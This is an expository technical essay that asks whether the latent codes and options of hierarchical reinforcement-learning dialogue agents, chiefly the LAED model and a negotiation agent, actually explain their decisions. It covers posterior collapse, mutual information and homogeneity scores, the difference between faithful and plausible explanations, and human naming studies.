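# Latent codes and options as explanations of what a reinforcement-learning agent decides

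## What it would take for a latent choice to explain a decision

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. Some of these agents decide in two steps. They first choose a high-level latent action, which is an unnamed category that the agent learned from data, and then produce the words or movements that carry it out. For example, when a user asks a train-booking agent for a train to Birmingham, the agent might pick code 7 from its learned codes and then produce the sentence "Which day would you like to travel?" An engineer who wonders why the agent asked that can look in the log and answer that it chose code 7.

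On its own, that answer explains very little. The 7 might stand for asking about missing details, but it might equally stand for all questions or for short sentences about trains. It might also stand for nothing, if the agent would have produced the same sentence under code 3. Even if it does stand for asking about missing details, the engineer still doesn't know why the agent asked instead of listing the trains to Birmingham straight away.

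Designers often claim more for the two-step structure than this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling Hierarchical Structure Between Dialogue Policy and Natural Language Generator*, wrote that the high-level choices in their dialogue system, HDNO, provide "the ability of explanation". Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and classed agents with a hierarchy of decisions as "inherently understandable", meaning that a person can interpret them by their form. But Saulières points out that researchers developed hierarchical agents for performance and generalisation, not for explanation, and that only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works in the survey focus on interpretability. The category therefore describes an agent's structure, and researchers still have to show case by case whether a person can learn anything true from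 it.

### The two-stage form and the bypass

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action from what it has observed. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the standard formulation, in which a policy maps each state of the environment to a probability for each available action, and learning adjusts those probabilities to raise the expected future reward. In most modern agents the mapping is a neural network, so nobody can simply read it.

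A dialogue agent receives a context c, which consists of the conversation so far and any database results, and produces an utterance x. An agent with no intermediate step uses a single network to compute p(x|c), the probability of the utterance given the context.

The two-stage form puts a latent variable in between. A latent variable, z, is an internal quantity whose values the system learns from data without human labels. The agent draws z from p(z|c), and then draws the utterance from p(x|z,c). Adding up over all the values z could take recovers the overall behaviour:

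p(x|c) = Σ_z p(z|c) · p(x|z,c)

The network that computes p(z|c) is the high-level policy, and the network that computes p(x|z,c) is the generator. Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018) built their dialogue model LAED this way in *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*.

The second term includes c because the generator receives the whole context as well as the chosen code. It can therefore produce the right words without relying on the code. In the extreme case, training leaves the generator insensitive to z. The high-level policy still picks code 7, the log still records it, and the equation still holds, but the sentence comes entirely from the context. Any route from context to output that does not pass through the latent choice is a bypass.

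Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, wrote the second term for their agent, LaRL, as p(x|z), with no c. This removes the bypass, so any two conversations that lead to code 7 give the same probabilities over sentences, however different the conversations were. But z then has to hold everything the sentence needs. Three latent variables with five values each, for example, allow 125 combinations, which is just under seven bits per turn. Closing the bypass also does not make the code readable, because a code can determine the sentence completely and still group sentences in a way that makes no sense to anyone.

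### Codes and latent vectors

The latent variable can be discrete or continuous. A discrete latent takes one of a fixed number of values. A code is one such value or a combination of them, so M variables with K values each give K^M possible codes. A continuous latent is a vector of real numbers, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread the high-level policy computes from the context.

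Discrete codes are easier to use in explanations than latent vectors. An engineer can collect every utterance that the agent produced under code 7, read them, and try to name what they have in common. Two latent vectors are almost never identical, so someone has to cluster them first, and that person, not the agent, chooses the number of clusters. Zhao and colleagues chose discrete variables for LAED partly for this reason and partly because language has natural categories, such as topics, that codes can correspond to. HDNO, by contrast, uses a Gaussian vector.

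They also set two conditions for a latent to be interpretable. It should capture salient features of the whole sentence, and its meaning should not depend on the context. The second condition is harder to meet. If code 7 goes with questions about dates early in a conversation and with farewells late in it, someone who reads the sentences with that code will find a mixture, and can tell what the code means only if they already know the conversation.

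### Options

Outside dialogue, the usual name for a high-level action is an option. Sutton and colleagues defined an option by three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start it
- a policy, which picks the low-level actions while it runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

Their example is an option for opening a door. The agent can start it only where there is a door, follows a policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and stops when the door is open. A policy over options selects an option, lets it run until it terminates, and then selects the next. An ordinary action also counts as an option, one that always lasts a single step.

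Unlike a bare code, an option has duration. Sutton and colleagues note that when options last several steps, the agent's next action depends on the option it is following as well as on the current state. Two robots can stand in the same spot in front of the same door and do different things, because one is partway through opening it and the other is on its way to the charger. Saying that the first robot is opening the door therefore adds information that the state does not contain.

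However, the option in the door example is easier to interpret than a learned one because a person wrote it, named it, and specified when it should stop. An option that an agent learns is three mathematical objects without a name, so the engineer has to go back to the logs to work out what it does.

Dialogue fits the same scheme if each turn is an option and each word is a low-level action, as in HDNO. The option ends when the generator produces an end-of-sentence symbol.

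### How an agent learns a latent nobody labelled

Most of the dialogue systems learn z with some version of one training objective, the variational objective. In the form that Zhao and colleagues start from in the LAED paper, a recognition network reads a human utterance x and gives a probability to each code, q(z|x). A generator then tries to rebuild the utterance from the code. Training maximises

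E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The left-hand term is high when the generator can reconstruct the utterance from the code. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows as the recognition network's distribution moves away from a prior, p(z), that the designers fix in advance. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The prior is usually uniform for codes and a standard Gaussian for latent vectors.

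Suppose there are ten codes with a uniform prior. If the recognition network puts all its probability on one code, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If it spreads its probability evenly, the penalty is zero, but the code contains no information about the utterance. Putting all the probability on one code therefore improves the training objective only if the code raises the log-probability of rebuilding the utterance by more than 2.3. A powerful generator may predict sentences so well from their own earlier words that the code never helps that much, and training then leaves z unused, which is known as posterior collapse.

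The recognition network can't run in a live conversation because it reads finished utterances, so the high-level policy p(z|c) has to take over. In LAED, this policy learns to predict from the context the code that the recognition network would have given to the human's reply. One version of LaRL already draws z from p(z|c) during this training, and multiplies the penalty by a weight β between 0 and 1. LaRL uses reward only afterwards, to adjust the high-level policy to complete more tasks, and leaves the generator unchanged.

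The objective rewards codes that help to rebuild sentences, and it does not refer to requests, offers or any other human category. Whether the codes also match categories that people use depends on the data and the network, so somebody has to check.

### Dialogue acts and the MultiWOZ data

The categories researchers most often check against are dialogue acts. A dialogue act is the function of an utterance, such as requesting a date, offering a hotel or saying goodbye. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) represents each act as an intent plus slots and values. Informing someone that a hotel is expensive becomes inform(domain=hotel, price=expensive), and the sentence about the day of travel would be a request with the slot "day".

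MultiWOZ is also the dataset used by several of the dialogue systems. It holds 10,438 written conversations, each between a person acting as a tourist and another acting as a clerk in an information centre who can search a database. The conversations cover seven domains, including trains, hotels and restaurants. In one, the tourist wants a train that reaches Birmingham New Street by 16:15, and the clerk replies, "What day would you like to travel?" Crowd workers labelled the turns with 13 types of dialogue act, including inform, request, recommend, offer booking and bye.

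These labels are useful but imperfect. In an early trial, Budzianowski and colleagues found many very poor annotations, and they kept only workers who had passed two tests. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.704 to 0.884. Almost 60% of turns carry more than one act. For example, the clerk who books the Birmingham train confirms the booking and asks in the same turn whether the tourist needs anything else. A code that described that turn well would not stand for just one act.

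Systems trained on MultiWOZ usually come with three scores. As Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, define them:

| Score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Inform | The share of dialogues in which, for every domain, the last place or train offered meets the user's constraints |
| Success | The share in which the system also mentions every detail the user was supposed to ask for, such as a phone number |
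| BLEU | How far the words and short phrases of each response overlap with what the human clerk wrote |

All three work on text in which placeholders stand for names, numbers and addresses. In the usual test, the agent receives a human conversation up to some point and writes the next turn. The human version of that turn then replaces the agent's before it writes another, so its mistakes don't affect later turns.

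Nekvinda and Dušek re-evaluated 13 systems and showed that the published scores cannot be compared directly. The systems used five different styles of placeholder, and only 17.52% of the responses containing a placeholder were identical in all five. Seven of the 13 papers reported only these three scores, and two included human ratings of whole dialogues.

None of the scores involves z, so they cannot show whether z explains a decision, even if everyone scored agents the same way. An agent could reach a high Success rate with codes that mean nothing or that its generator ignores. A higher Success score shows that the agent mentions more of what users want, but it does not show what code 7 means.

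### Measuring what a code carries

Two quantities do involve z, and both are calculated from entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has zero.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Between codes and utterances it is

I(z;x) = H(z) − H(z|x)

where H(z|x) is the uncertainty about the code that remains once the utterance is known. If the recognition network assigns codes at random, seeing the utterance removes no uncertainty and the mutual information is zero. This makes it a good alarm for posterior collapse. Zhao and colleagues in fact proved that the penalty in the variational objective, averaged over the data, equals the mutual information plus a second term for how unevenly the data as a whole fall across the codes. The objective therefore contains a direct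 charge on the very thing an explanation needs.

A latent code can have high mutual information with an utterance without being meaningful. For example, a code that recorded only whether a sentence has more than ten words would carry up to one bit about the utterance, but it would be useless for explaining what the agent is doing.

Homogeneity brings in the human categories. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, introduced it as a way to judge any clustering for which people have labelled the true classes:

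homogeneity = 1 − H(class|code) / H(class)

The score is the share of the uncertainty about the class that knowing the code removes. It is 1 when every code contains members of only one class, and 0 when every code has the same mix of classes as the data overall.

The scale is harsher than it looks. Suppose there are ten utterances, five offers and five goodbyes, and two codes. Code 1 holds four offers and one goodbye, and code 2 holds one offer and four goodbyes. A person who named the codes "offer" and "goodbye" would be right for eight utterances out of ten, a purity of 80%. For homogeneity, the uncertainty about the class before seeing the code is one bit. Inside either code the split is 4 to 1, which leaves

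−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

so homogeneity is 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28. Neither number is wrong. Purity starts from a generous baseline, since codes that had nothing to do with the classes would still have scored at least 50% here, while homogeneity starts from zero. But a reader who meets a homogeneity of 0.28 and takes it for "28% correct" will think much worse of the codes than they deserve.

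The opposite error is also possible. Rosenberg and Hirschberg observe that giving every item its own cluster produces perfect homogeneity but a worthless clustering. They pair homogeneity with a second score, completeness, which measures whether all members of a class land in the same cluster. Zhao and colleagues used homogeneity alone for LAED because a uniform prior spreads the data evenly over the codes. A common act must therefore occupy several codes, and completeness would lower the model's score for a result the designers intended.

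That is reasonable, but it removes the safeguard. If the same ten utterances are dealt at random into five codes of two, the utterances in a pair match four times in nine, and the average homogeneity is about 0.44. That is well above the 0.28 of the two codes that did separate offers from goodbyes. Rosenberg and Hirschberg recommend their measures for comparing clusterings regardless of the number of clusters or data points, which is too optimistic for homogeneity by itself when there are few utterances per code. A score means little without the number of codes, the number of utterances and, ideally, the score that random codes would have got.

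### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose code 7 passes all of this. Nearly all its utterances ask for missing details, and five out of five people agree on the name. "It chose to ask for a missing detail" now sounds like an explanation, but it may still be plausible without being faithful, a distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. It can have either property without the other, and they argue that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the most dangerous, for instance when a judge relies on a system's account of why a defendant seems likely to reoffend.

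Several of their guidelines apply to latent choices. They hold that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it, so a two-stage design is not enough to show that a model is interpretable. They argue that people's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also warn against using human-provided labels to evaluate faithfulness, because such labels bias the result towards what people think the model should do.

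Homogeneity is such a comparison with human labels. It can show that a code is easy to name but, because of the bypass, not that the code had any effect. If the high-level policy and the generator both respond to the context, code 7 and requests for missing details can appear together every time, giving a perfect homogeneity score, even if the generator never uses the code. The direct check is to intervene by replacing code 7 with another code while holding the conversation fixed, and see whether the words change.

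Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there is always some input where it fails. Code 7, for example, may describe what the agent does reliably in train bookings but poorly in hotel bookings.

### Four questions for any latent

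How much "because it chose code 7" is worth comes down to four questions.

1. Does the latent have a stable meaning?
2. Does it control behaviour?
3. Does anyone know the reason for choosing it?
4. Does it help a person?

Evidence that a code has a stable meaning comes from homogeneity among the utterances assigned to it, from people naming the code, and above all from other people checking that name against new utterances. The name should fit across conversations as well as within one.

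Showing that a code controls a decision requires intervening on the code or using a design in which the agent can't bypass it, preferably both. Control is independent of whether the code has a clear meaning. A code may drastically change the agent's words in ways that nobody can summarise, or it may have a perfect name and change nothing.

Designers tend not to explain why the agent chose a particular latent. A latent with a clear name and full control over the sentence describes well what the agent was doing, but the high-level policy that selected it is a neural network as opaque as any other. Saying that the agent asked for the day because it chose to ask for a missing detail leaves that choice unexplained. An explanation would have to connect the code to the context, for example by showing that the agent stops choosing the code once the user has mentioned Friday but keeps choosing it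 when the user has mentioned only the price.

Whether the latent helps a person has to be tested with people. One test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe gives people the input and the explanation, but not the model, and asks them to predict what the model will decide. Another measures whether people do their own task better with the explanation. The second test doesn't measure faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust it, but not how it reached any of its answers.

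## Sentence codes that people could name: the LAED dialogue model

In 2018, the older kind of dialogue system picked each act from a hand-written list, such as informing the user of a location and a time, and an engineer could read that act in the log. But somebody had to write out every act in advance, which became impractical as the range of topics grew. Neural systems needed no such list, but they generated words directly from the conversation, without an intermediate step that an engineer could read. Zhao and colleagues built LAED, a neural system that learns its own list of acts from unlabelled conversations, to get the benefits of both.

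LAED learned entirely by imitating human conversations, not by reinforcement learning, which its designers mention only as future work. It is relevant here because explaining a decision by a code requires knowing what the code means, and Zhao and colleagues tested whether people could tell what LAED's codes meant.

### Why the recognition network doesn't see the conversation

They set two conditions for an interpretable code. First, it must capture salient features of the whole response, which mostly depends on training. Second, it must mean the same thing in every context, and this condition shaped the design of the system.

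If the recognition network, which assigns codes to human responses, could also read the conversation, it might use code 7 for "Which day?" after a question about trains and for "Which area?" after a question about hotels. A decoder that also reads the conversation could still rebuild both sentences correctly. Training would not discourage this reuse, since it lets a small set of codes represent more sentences, but it would break the second condition.

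Conditional variational autoencoders, a common design for dialogue models at the time, have this weakness. Their recognition network and decoder both receive the context, so, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the training objective encourages codes that are informative about the response only in combination with the context.

LAED learns its codes without any conversational context. Its recognition network encodes the response alone, and a decoder used only in training has to reconstruct the response from the code alone. If code 7 stood for two unrelated questions, the decoder would have no basis for choosing between them. The high-level policy and the generator are added only after the codes are learned. This order preserves the codes' meaning as labels for sentences, but the generator can still bypass them because it also receives the conversation.

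### How the standard objective empties the code

Zhao and colleagues first tried the standard variational objective with discrete codes, but it led to posterior collapse, in which the distribution over codes was the same for every sentence. To explain this, they split the average penalty over a whole dataset into the two parts described in the previous section, mutual information and unevenness.

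For one sentence, the penalty KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) is the average of log q(z|x) − log p(z) over the codes that the recognition network might assign. Over all sentences, the log q(z|x) part averages to −H(z|x). The −log p(z) part depends only on how often each code occurs in the data as a whole, written q(z). It equals H(z) plus the divergence of q(z) from the prior. Putting the parts together gives

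E_x[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = H(z) − H(z|x) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = I(z;x) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

With ten codes, a uniform prior and natural logarithms, three simple cases look like this:

| How the network assigns codes | Standard penalty | Mutual information | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One definite code per sentence, all ten used equally | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Code 7 for every sentence | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
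| Equal probability on all ten codes for every sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The codes in the top row are as informative as ten codes can be, but the standard penalty is the same for them as for the useless codes below.

The reconstruction term instead rewards informative codes, because they help the decoder rebuild sentences. If the decoder is powerful enough to fit any distribution, this reward and the penalty cancel. The best average score such a decoder can reach is −H(x|z), which equals I(z;x) − H(x), and the penalty subtracts the same I(z;x). An informative code therefore scores no better than an empty one, and it scores worse if the decoder uses the code imperfectly. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) make the similar point that, in general, models can have identical scores on this objective but differ in what their latents do.

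LAED fixes this by adding I(z;x) to the objective. This cancels the penalty on information and leaves only the unevenness term, so the penalty is now zero for the top row of the table and still 2.3 for the code 7 row. The resulting model is called DI-VAE, short for discrete information variational autoencoder.

Computing the unevenness exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every training step. Zhao and colleagues approximate it by averaging the code probabilities over a small batch of sentences and comparing that average with the prior. With a batch of one, the average is that sentence's distribution, and the method becomes the standard objective. As they raised the batch size from 2 to 60, the mutual information rose, levelling off after about 30.

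They compared the objectives on the Penn Treebank, a standard English text corpus, using 20 latent variables with ten values each. The standard objective alone gave a mutual information of zero. With two known remedies, one of which phases the penalty in gradually, it reached 0.286. DI-VAE reached 1.18 without either remedy. It also rebuilt sentences better, with a perplexity of 52.53 against 70.84 (perplexity is roughly the number of words that remain plausible at each step, so lower is better). The mutual information figures are probably averages per variable, because *Dispersed Exponential Family Mixture VAEs for Interpretable Text Generation* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports a per-variable average of 1.14 for DI-VAE on the same corpus. If so, each variable in LAED carried about half of the maximum of 2.3 for ten values.

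Several small variables also worked better than one large one. With about 1,000 possible codes in each case, a single variable with 1,000 values had a mutual information of 0.335, while five variables with four values each had 0.809. The drawback is that the meaning then lies in the combination of values. When Zhao and colleagues changed one sentence's code one variable at a time, a remark about keeping a record of cheques turned into several about credit cards and finally into "Right you know a lot of times". It would be hard to name what any one of those changes did, so people can only hope to name a whole code, such as 1-4-2.

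### Is the penalty really to blame?

The identity behind the repair is correct but less new than the LAED paper suggests. *Improve variational autoEncoder with auxiliary softmax multiclassifier* (2019) credits the same decomposition to Hoffman and Johnson (2016). Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their final objective matches the one in *InfoVAE* (2017), which derives it differently.

The penalty on information does not seem to be the only cause of the collapse, since a version without it reached a mutual information of only 0.349 in the Penn Treebank experiment. Zhao and colleagues explain that this version overfitted its training data. Much of DI-VAE's higher mutual information seems to come from the term that spreads sentences over the codes.

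Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, give a theoretical reason for doubt. They analysed a simple model with linear networks and continuous latents, whose likelihood can be maximised directly, without a variational penalty. Training could still get stuck with some latents unused if the model's assumed noise level was too high, so that real variation counted as noise. The variational objective added no further points where training could get stuck in this way. This shows that collapse can happen without the penalty, but it doesn't refute the account in LAED, because a linear model is very different from one that learns discrete codes for sentences.

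The problem has become harder with large language models. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, tried to add a latent variable for the solution strategy to models that could already solve the problems. Such a model already produces the right distribution of answers without the latent, so ignoring the latent is optimal under the standard objective, and the models in their experiments did ignore it. They then gave extra weight to the words that were hard for the original model to predict, since strategies tend to diverge there. LAED avoided the difficulty by learning its codes with a decoder that had no other information to use.

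### Codes from the sentence and codes from its neighbours

DI-VAE has to rebuild the sentence it reads, so its codes keep whatever helps reproduce the words. Zhao and colleagues also trained DI-VST, whose codes have to predict the sentences before and after the one it reads. The idea is that an utterance's function depends on where people use it. For example, a question about the day of travel tends to follow a request for a train and precede the name of a day, however the clerk phrases it.

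The two models group sentences differently. DI-VST would put "Can I get a restaurant" and "I am looking for a restaurant" under one code, while DI-VAE may give them different codes. Another DI-VST code, which the annotators named "requests", includes both "how about other coffee?" and "11 am please". The two share no words, but in both the user tells the system what they want.

Huang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *MALA*, criticise codes learned through reconstruction for following wording instead of intention. In their example, "Was there a particular section of town you were looking for?" asks for an area, and "Did you have a particular type of attraction you were looking for?" asks for a type. The two get the same code because they are worded alike, while another way of asking for the area gets a different one. The example doesn't show how often this happens. *MALA* instead groups utterances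 by how they change the record of what the user wants, which requires people to label that record for at least some of the data.

DI-VST needs no labels, but it is less likely to separate sentences that do different things at the same point in a conversation, because its code predicts only the neighbouring sentences. For example, a clerk might respond to a question by answering it or by first asking for a detail. *Data-Efficient Goal-Oriented Conversation with Dialogue Knowledge Transfer Networks* (2019) later treated DI-VAE and DI-VST as complementary, using DI-VAE for what the user asks and DI-VST for what the system does in reply.

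Higher mutual information does not mean better codes here either. On Daily Dialog, a set of 13,118 everyday conversations, DI-VST without the spreading term had the highest mutual information, 1.359 against 1.028 with the term, but it predicted the neighbouring sentences no better.

### What the codes turned out to mean

To compare codes with human categories, Zhao and colleagues used three variables with five values each, which allows 125 codes. They assigned each utterance its most probable code and computed homogeneity on Daily Dialog and on Switchboard, a collection of 2,400 telephone conversations.

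| Human categories | DI-VAE codes | DI-VST codes |
|---|---|---|
| Acts in Switchboard | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Topics in Switchboard | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Acts in Daily Dialog | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Emotions in Daily Dialog | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Neither model scores higher on both sets of acts. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because Switchboard distinguishes 42 acts and Daily Dialog only five. Fine distinctions depend on the exact words, which DI-VAE keeps, while broad ones depend more on the surrounding conversation. This is plausible, but it remains a guess, because there are only two datasets and they differ in many other ways. How interpretable a code is by this measure therefore depends on whose categories it is compared with.

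They give no score for random codes, but later experiments by Shi and colleagues provide a rough substitute. On Daily Dialog, also with 125 codes, one of their models had a mutual information of 0.00 and still scored 0.08 on acts. Another had a mutual information of 0.03 and scored 0.08 on emotions. Nearly empty codes can get such scores because the score uses the most probable code even when it is barely more probable than the rest. The 0.34 for acts is well above these scores, but the 0.09 for emotions is barely higher.

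Zhao and colleagues got stronger evidence by asking people about the codes. They used the Stanford Multi-Domain Dialog data, which has 3,031 conversations about navigation, weather and scheduling and no dialogue-act labels. Two experts saw five random utterances from each code and named the code to fit as many of them as possible. Five crowd workers then saw the name with five different utterances from the same code and selected those that fitted. The researchers mixed in utterances from outside the code so that workers couldn't do well by selecting at random.

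| Result | DI-VAE codes | DI-VST codes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fresh utterances that matched the name | 71.3% | 74.9% |
| Agreement between the experts | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| Agreement among the workers (κ) | 0.52 | 0.48 |

This is a good design because it tests each name on sentences that the experts hadn't seen. Anyone can find a name for five sentences after reading them, but here the names also fitted the new sentences nearly three-quarters of the time. The utterances came from anywhere in the data, so a code whose meaning changed with the conversation would have produced a mixture and a low match rate. The study is therefore an indirect test of the second condition, at least within three narrow domains.

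The match rate depends on how broad the names are. Both models had a code named "requests", which will fit a large share of what users say to an assistant in a car. A code named "ask schedule info" is much more informative to an engineer, even if its match rate is the same. The study also lacks a comparison with names that experts gave to random groups of sentences. The workers agreed only moderately on whether a sentence fitted a name, with κ around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

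Shi and colleagues repeated the study on the same data with three annotators. The codes from their model, which adds a continuous latent to the discrete one, had a mean consistency score of 3.35, compared with 3.08 for DI-VAE, a statistically significant difference. People can therefore name codes from more than one kind of model.

### Whether the generator follows the code

The naming study used only human sentences, which the recognition network had sorted. For a code to explain what LAED does, the generator also has to produce sentences of the kind the code stands for. Zhao and colleagues checked this with attribute accuracy. The policy supplies a code for a test conversation, the generator writes a response, and the recognition network assigns a code to that response. The response counts as correct if the two codes match.

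They also trained a version with an attribute loss, which penalises the generator whenever the recognition network would not recover the intended code from its output. The table shows both versions and how often the policy's most probable code matched the one the recognition network gave to the human's actual response.

| Data | Codes | Attribute accuracy | With attribute loss | Code predicted from context |
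|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | DI-VAE | 93.5% | 94.8% | 51.5% |
| Stanford | DI-VST | 91.9% | 93.8% | 75.5% |
| Daily Dialog | DI-VAE | 88.4% | 93.6% | 35.8% |
| Daily Dialog | DI-VST | 78.5% | 86.1% | 47.5% |
| Switchboard | DI-VAE | 84.7% | 94.6% | 31.7% |
| Switchboard | DI-VST | 57.3% | 61.3% | 33.2% |

The obvious worry is that the generator could ignore the code and still match it, because the policy and the generator both read the same conversation. The right-hand column suggests that this is not the main explanation. A generator that ignored the code would give one fixed response to each conversation, since it always takes the most probable next word. The code of that response would match a code drawn from the policy only as often as the policy happened to draw it. On the Stanford data the policy's best guess at a DI-VAE code is right about half the time, so if its probabilities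 are reasonable, a generator working from context alone should score somewhere around half, and LAED scored 93.5%. (The argument assumes that the test drew codes at random from the policy, as the formula in the paper indicates. If it always used the most probable code, context alone could do much better.)

The bigger weakness is that the recognition network both defines the codes and checks whether a response has the right one. If it assigns some odd sentences to "scheduling", a generator that produces those sentences for that code gets a perfect score. The attribute loss makes this worse because it trains the generator using the same network, so the generator can learn wording that the network assigns to the right code but a person would not. The rise from 84.7% to 94.6% on Switchboard is therefore weak evidence that the responses fit their codes any better by human standards. Showing crowd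 workers the generated responses with the experts' names for the codes would have been a better check, but Zhao and colleagues left a human study of the generated dialogue to future work.

The paper does give one example in which the code changes and the conversation stays the same. A user asks, "Where does my friend live?" Under a code named "give loc info", the version with DI-VAE codes answers that Tom is at 753 University Ave. Under "give user info", it gives the user's own home address. Changing the code changes the system's answer, and the names describe the change correctly, but this is a single example that the designers picked.

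Altabaa and Lafferty have since run a systematic test of this sort on language models. They draw a latent value for one problem, use the same value on a related problem, and check whether the model solves both by the same strategy. The strategy labels come from parsing the solutions and are never used in training, so they provide an independent check. With their training objective, the strategy usually carried over. But when one model learned several kinds of task, such as sorting and solving equations, the same region of the latent space could stand for different strategies in different tasks, which LAED's second condition was meant to rule out.

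### Predicting the code from the conversation

The policy's accuracy is also relevant to why the system chooses a code. DI-VST codes are easier to predict from the conversation than DI-VAE codes on all three datasets, which makes sense because DI-VST learned its codes from where sentences occur. The gap is largest on the Stanford data, where accuracy is 75.5% for DI-VST and 51.5% for DI-VAE. DI-VST's accuracy is 82.1% on the system's side of those conversations alone.

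A low figure is not necessarily a fault in the policy, because there is often more than one reasonable thing to say next and the measure counts only the code of what the human said. Still, it shows a trade-off for anyone who wants explanations. For the question about the friend, the version with DI-VST codes gives "give loc info" a probability of 0.93, while the version with DI-VAE codes gives it 0.34 and "give user info" 0.22. The DI-VST choice follows closely from the question, so an engineer who has read the question learns little from it. The DI-VAE choice is more informative about what the system is about to do, but it is also more often wrong.

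Neither probability shows which part of the conversation led to the choice. Zhao and colleagues didn't test, for example, whether the policy stops choosing to ask for the date once the user has given one. The policy also learned only to match the codes of human responses, without any measure of whether the conversation succeeded. If it asks for a date, its training supports at most the explanation that people tended to ask for one in similar conversations, not that the policy asked because the answer would help complete the booking.

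## Codes defined by their effect on a negotiation

Negotiation provides a measure of success that LAED lacked, the quality of the deal each side gets. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2018) describes a negotiating agent whose codes represent a message's effect on the rest of the conversation, regardless of how the message is worded.

### The rules of the game

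Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, introduced a negotiation game and collected 5,808 conversations between people playing it. Two players see the same set of five to seven books, hats and balls, and must agree by chat on how to divide them. Each player has private point values for the items, which total 10 for the full set. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. When one player ends the conversation, each separately enters the deal they think they made, and if the entries conflict, both score zero. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

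The first agents for this game chose one word at a time. Training with reward made them tougher negotiators, but they tended to keep rephrasing the same demand. Lewis and colleagues also had to mix in more imitation of people to keep the agents' English from drifting. Yarats and Lewis partly blamed the design, in which the same parameters determined both what to offer and how to phrase it.

### Training a code on what follows the message

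In the newer agent, a separate network learns the codes first. It reads a message x_t and the set of items A, and assigns the message one of 50 codes, z_t. From the items and the codes so far, it predicts the next message, x_{t+1}, and the deal a_t that the players would make if the conversation stopped there. It doesn't have to reproduce x_t. The predictions can't use the words of earlier messages, so anything in x_t that helps to predict what follows has to fit into its code.

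The human data record a deal only at the end of each conversation. For earlier turns, Yarats and Lewis used a classifier that had learned to predict the final deal from the text, and applied it to the conversation so far. Its output, π_a, gives a probability for each possible deal. The loss for one turn is

−log p(x_{t+1} | A, z_{0:t}) + KL(p(a_t | A, z_{0:t}) ‖ π_a(a | A, x_{0:t}))

where z_{0:t} means all the codes up to that turn. The left-hand term is small when the codes predict the reply well, and the right-hand term is small when they point to the same deal as the full text.

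Suppose there are two hats. "I'd like one hat" and "I'd like two hats" are nearly the same sentence, so a code that only had to help rebuild the wording would gain little from separating them. But they lead to different deals, so giving them the same code would make the deal harder to predict. "I want the hat" and "You can have everything except the hat" share few words but lead to the same deal and similar replies, so one code can serve for both. DI-VST, the version of LAED that learned from neighbouring sentences, had no deal to predict.

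The network learns which code to give each message by expectation maximization, a method that alternates between assigning codes and improving the network. For each message, it tries all 50 codes and keeps the one with the highest value of

log p(x_{t+1}, a_t | A, z, z_{0:t−1}) + log p(z | A, x_t)

The left-hand part measures how well the code predicts what followed, and the right-hand part measures how probable the code is given the message. Training then adjusts the network's parameters as if that code were correct and continues with the next batch of conversations.

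A message's code therefore depends partly on the reply it got. Two identical offers could receive different codes if one partner accepted and the other refused. The right-hand part of the score uses only the message and the items, which discourages this but doesn't prevent it. So the codes don't fully meet LAED's condition that a code should mean the same thing in every context.

### Turning a code into a message

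Once the codes are fixed, Yarats and Lewis train the two networks that produce the agent's messages. The generator learns to write each human message from its code and the conversation so far. The high-level policy learns to predict a code from the items, the agent's private values and the conversation so far, because in live use the rest of the conversation hasn't happened yet.

The generator receives neither the private values nor the list of items, so the agent's preferences can influence its next message only through the code. But the conversation can still influence the message directly, so the generator might write "ok" under many different codes if the partner has just proposed a deal.

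### Planning over codes

Lewis and colleagues had already given their agents a planning method called rollouts. The agent samples several candidate messages, simulates the rest of the conversation several times after each, and sends the candidate with the best average score. A simulated conversation's score is the value of its deal multiplied by the classifier's probability for that deal, because players who enter different deals get nothing.

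The candidate messages sampled by this method may all be paraphrases of each other. Ten samples could all ask for the hat and both books, and then it hardly matters which one the agent sends. Yarats and Lewis instead take the most probable distinct codes and generate the most probable message for each.

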